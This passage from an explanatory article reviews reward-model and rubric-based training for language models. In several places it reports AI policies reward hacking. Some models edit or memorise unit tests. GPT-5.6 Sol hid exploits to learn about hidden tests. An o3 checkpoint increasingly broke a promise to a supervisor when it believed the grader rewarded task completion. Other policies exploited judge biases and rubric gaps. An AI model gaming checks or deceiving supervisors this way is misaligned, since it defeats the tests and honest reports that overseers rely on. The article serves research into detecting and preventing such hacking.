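However, the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that, for a policy at any given distance from its starting point, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

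KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of harm. Some changes to the policy increase it a lot without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. For instance, a policy that learns to open every answer with a flattering sentence might have a low KL divergence from the original policy.

### Are fixed checks safer?

Wolfe's stronger remedy is to use RLVR where possible, because its fixed checks are harder to exploit than a neural network. Developers can then train on more data and for more iterations with less risk of instability. Wolfe credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning models.

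As support, Wolfe quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model R1-Zero. DeepSeek used no neural reward model because it found that one may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining it would have taken additional resources and complicated the process. Gao and colleagues' calculation supports this kind of retraining, but a developer with a reliable answer key can avoid it.

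A fixed check has no learned preference for long answers, but a policy can still pass it without doing the task. Suppose three unit tests check a sorting program. A program that stores the three expected answers and returns them gets full reward without sorting anything. If the policy can edit the tests, it can get full reward without even storing the answers.

Reward hacking has happened in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes two models that the safety group Redwood Research trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both learned to modify the test files. The paper also cites an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. According to the forum post *Reward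 hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in recent reinforcement learning runs. Its author expects difficult hacks to become more common as models become able to carry them out.

None of these cases compares a learned reward with a fixed one on the same tasks, so they don't refute Wolfe's claim that fixed checks carry less risk. But they weaken the inference that fixed checks are safe to scale up because they are harder to exploit. A more capable policy trained for longer also has more opportunities to find a gap in the tests.

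### Learning what the grader wants

A policy might learn a general tendency to act on what it believes its grader rewards, rather than just a particular trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency, called reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

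When the grader and the developer prefer the same thing, a model's behaviour doesn't show which of them it is following. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the two disagree. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and the developer prefers another, while the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The documents had to describe both parties because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that others shared its preference.

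To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

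| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The researchers also measured Redwood's two test-editing models. On one coding-style choice, training to exploit unit tests had raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

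The o3 result comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning on invented documents may have had side effects. It also provides little direct evidence about reward models, since the documents describe an automatic code grader of the kind used in RLVR, and the study did not measure how policies exploit a learned scorer. The result is more relevant to Wolfe's case for fixed checks, because it suggests that a policy can become more responsive to what a grader supposedly rewards even when the grader applies fixed rules.

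The possibility matters for learned reward models because Gao and colleagues thought the policies behind their 2022 curves were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could do so.

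## Can an LLM judge with a rubric replace the reward model?

An LLM judge needs only a prompt that describes the task and the standard, so a developer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt instead of collecting new comparisons. Wolfe sees LLM judges with detailed rubrics as a promising way to bring large-scale reinforcement learning to tasks that no fixed check can grade.

### Judging with a language model

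Wolfe describes three common setups for an LLM judge. In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one. In single-response scoring, it rates one response on a scale such as 1 to 5. Reference-guided scoring adds a correct or expert answer to either setup. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, whereas rating them singly takes 16. But single ratings fluctuate more, because the judge has to apply the same scale every time. Wolfe also advises asking for an explanation before the score, since an explanation written afterwards can't affect the score.

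In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% of the time, which Wolfe notes is about how often human annotators agree with each other. Wolfe finds this unsurprising because most modern language models are fine-tuned on human preference data. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) had earlier reported a larger gap between GPT-4 and human judges. GPT-4 preferred its own responses to the alternative in 88% of cases, while people preferred GPT-4's responses in only 48%. Part of the gap may be because people could declare a tie and GPT-4 could not.

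Wolfe lists five biases in LLM judges. A judge may favour a response because of its place in the prompt (position bias), because it is long (verbosity bias) or because the judge wrote it (self-enhancement bias). Judges also have trouble grading answers to questions they can't solve (capability bias), and they may bunch their ratings, such as by giving mostly 3s on a five-point scale (distribution bias). To reduce position bias, developers can have the model judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Using several different models as judges reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own writing, reference answers help with hard questions, and example ratings help calibrate the scale. None of these four remedies deals directly with verbosity bias, which reward models can also learn.

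### From judging to training

A policy trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit these biases, and Wolfe counts this among the biggest risks of the method.

Wolfe's precedents come from safety training. Developers revise safety rules often, and under RLHF each revision could require new preference data. With Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) and Deliberative Alignment (OpenAI, 2024), developers instead give the written rules to a strong model, which uses them to generate training data or evaluate outputs. Wolfe calls these rules "basically a safety rubric", but warns that the approach works only where the judge is known to perform well.

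A single list also can't cover what makes a good answer to every question in medicine or physics, so researchers began writing a separate rubric for each prompt, initially for evaluation. For HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote grading criteria for each of 5,000 medical conversations.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind for training. A strong language model reads a prompt and its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The policy then writes 16 responses to the prompt, and a judge grades them against the rubric to produce their rewards. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares these rewards and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

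Under explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria passed / total weight of all criteria

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. One question in the medical training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A simplified rubric with one criterion of each kind has a total weight of 2.9.

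| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reward if the response fails only this criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 |
| Notes that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 |
| Avoids recommending the full calculated dose at once | Pitfall | 0.9 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 |

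Gunjal and colleagues explain in a footnote that they phrase pitfalls positively so that a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake. A response that recommends nothing therefore still scores 0.9/2.9, or 0.31. Under the rubric-generation instructions in their appendix, however, pitfalls describe the mistake, begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and carry a weight of −1 or −2. If a developer combined that wording with the fixed weight of +0.9, the policy would earn reward for making the mistake.

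Under implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1. The developers don't have to choose numerical weights, but it is harder to tell how much each criterion counted. Wolfe notes that explicit aggregation gives more control over each criterion but needs tuning and can be fragile. RLVR is a special case of the explicit formula, with a single criterion that a program checks.

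### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained other copies on the judge's direct 1–10 rating, on its rating against a reference answer, and on a fixed list of generic criteria. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions.

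Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. The generic list did poorly because it missed what each prompt required. As Wolfe notes, the rubrics did only slightly better than the judge with a reference answer.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

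| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| LLM-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| LLM-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with direct rating, the reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone 8.1, and a rubric based on the reference 12.0. In Gunjal and colleagues' table, the weakest rubric method beat the reference-guided judge by only 0.3 points, though they write that it significantly surpassed that judge. Rubrics had a clear advantage only when an expert or an expert's answer informed them. Wolfe similarly concludes that purely synthetic rubrics are suboptimal. Someone therefore still has to supply expertise for each prompt, which limits the savings.

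The weights mattered less than the worked example might suggest. In a further test, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls didn't change it. The researchers suspect a language model has trouble anticipating the mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague to help.

Rubrics also made small judges more useful. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the rewards, the trained policy scored 22.0% with direct ratings and 26.7% with rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gain was smaller, from 25.3% to 27.9%.

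GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, which weakens the main medical result. A policy that learned to exploit the model's grading errors during training could have used the same errors to raise its HealthBench score. The multiple-choice results largely avoid this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

### Updating rubrics as the policy changes

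Two other papers that Wolfe covers use the policy's behaviour to improve the rubric. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a system called Rubicon with over 10,000 rubrics. In early training runs, their policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the exploits by type and wrote a rubric to detect them. A response that fails a critical criterion of this kind can lose the reward from all the others. The researchers report that the new rubric made training more stable and allowed longer runs.

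After training on only about 5,000 examples, their model, Rubicon-preview, gained an average of 5.2 points over its starting model on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later tested the same model on its own set of five benchmarks and found an average gain of 2.4 points, with improvements on three and declines on two.

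A rubric built from past hacks can miss new ones. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore updated the rubrics throughout training. Their policy searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write criteria for each prompt. At each training step, the language model compares several of the policy's responses and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For instance, if the policy copies source text word for word to make its citations look precise, a new criterion can penalise copying. The system drops new criteria that give every response the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most, so it can discourage a trick only while some responses still avoid it.

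Changing the rubrics improved the average score by up to 2 points over keeping the initial ones. In a separate test that began from a score of 54.7, training with one general rubric raised the score to 54.8, rubrics written from the language model's memory raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on search results raised it to 56.7. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean better benchmark results.

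### Rubric judges trained on preference pairs

The judges in these systems are general-purpose language models, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a specialised one in *OpenRubrics*. They gave preference pairs to a language model and asked it to write criteria that explained why the chosen response was better. They then kept only the rubrics that led a judge to pick the chosen response, and used this data to train two models. One writes rubrics, and the other, Rubric-RM, compares two responses using a rubric.

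The 8-billion-parameter version of Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on a collection of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for RM-R1-7B, the strongest competing model of similar size. The same Qwen model without the special training scored only 57.7% when prompted to write and apply a rubric, so most of Rubric-RM's advantage must come from training. Wolfe notes that the gains were largest on instruction following, where criteria are explicit, and infers that supervising more subjective tasks is still an open problem.

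In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the rubric writer and the judge together in a system called Rubric-ARM. They first held the writer fixed and rewarded the judge for predicting the recorded preference. Then they held the judge fixed and rewarded the writer when its rubric led the judge to the right choice. Rubric-ARM's average score was 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, but it was only 72.4% when they trained the writer first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 78.5% on the same tests.

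Both systems still learn from preference pairs, as a conventional reward model does. They make the reward model write out its criteria, but they don't remove it. Liu and colleagues even used two conventional reward models to rank responses and decide which to mark as chosen in the science and medical parts of OpenRubrics.

There is some evidence that switching to a rubric-based judge improves the policy. Xu and colleagues compare copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with DPO on preferences from different scorers. The copy trained with a conventional Skywork reward model from 2024 averaged 47.9 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 48.6 for Rubric-RM and 51.7 for Rubric-ARM. The first two figures come from earlier papers, so the training runs may have differed in other ways. Newer Skywork models are also stronger than the one used here.

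### How policies exploit rubrics

Wolfe calls rubrics "a practical middle ground" between fixed checks and preference labels. Wolfe considers them most reliable when the criteria are specific, grounded in reference answers or search results, and carefully curated, usually with human oversight. Policies can still exploit rubrics, and Wolfe says robustness in highly subjective areas is an unsolved problem, but expects rubric-based training to become a general tool as judges improve.

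Better judges help, but they solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge or a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper with three of the same authors. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

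At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as passed and counted how many the whole panel rejected. The table shows the rejected share of these criteria, weighted by importance.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

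With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with learned reward models. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. Both judges sometimes accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the response never stated, or treated a related topic as a match. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each kind were similar.

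Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. If the drop shrinks during training, the policy is learning to write such answers without being shown the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and it levelled off or reversed when the weak judge's reward had become misleading.

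Mahmoud and colleagues' result about the rubrics themselves is more serious for Wolfe's position. They had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers had gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Verbosity bias can't easily explain why the panel preferred the starting model without the rubric, because it would have favoured the trained policy's longer answers.

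This probably happened because the rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that a response could meet by adding something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead, which fits the earlier trouble with pitfalls. HealthBench also puts 76.1% of its weight on including things, so some of the improvement in *Rubrics as Rewards* may also reflect fuller answers more than better ones.

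These findings are based on language models' judgements and one training run per setting. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the balance of the criteria would stop the decline, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Attempts to make rubrics safer

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see when a policy began to exploit them. This lets researchers test defences in a controlled way, which is hard when a judge has several unknown biases.

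One defence is to use fewer subjective judgements. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends checking criteria with a program wherever possible and, for the rest, showing the judge only the information it needs. Rubrics can also catch errors that fixed checks miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematical solutions that a check of the final answer would have accepted.

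Other methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics against responses written to exploit them. A judge gave these responses high scores 46.4% of the time with the original rubrics and 36.0% of the time with the repaired ones.
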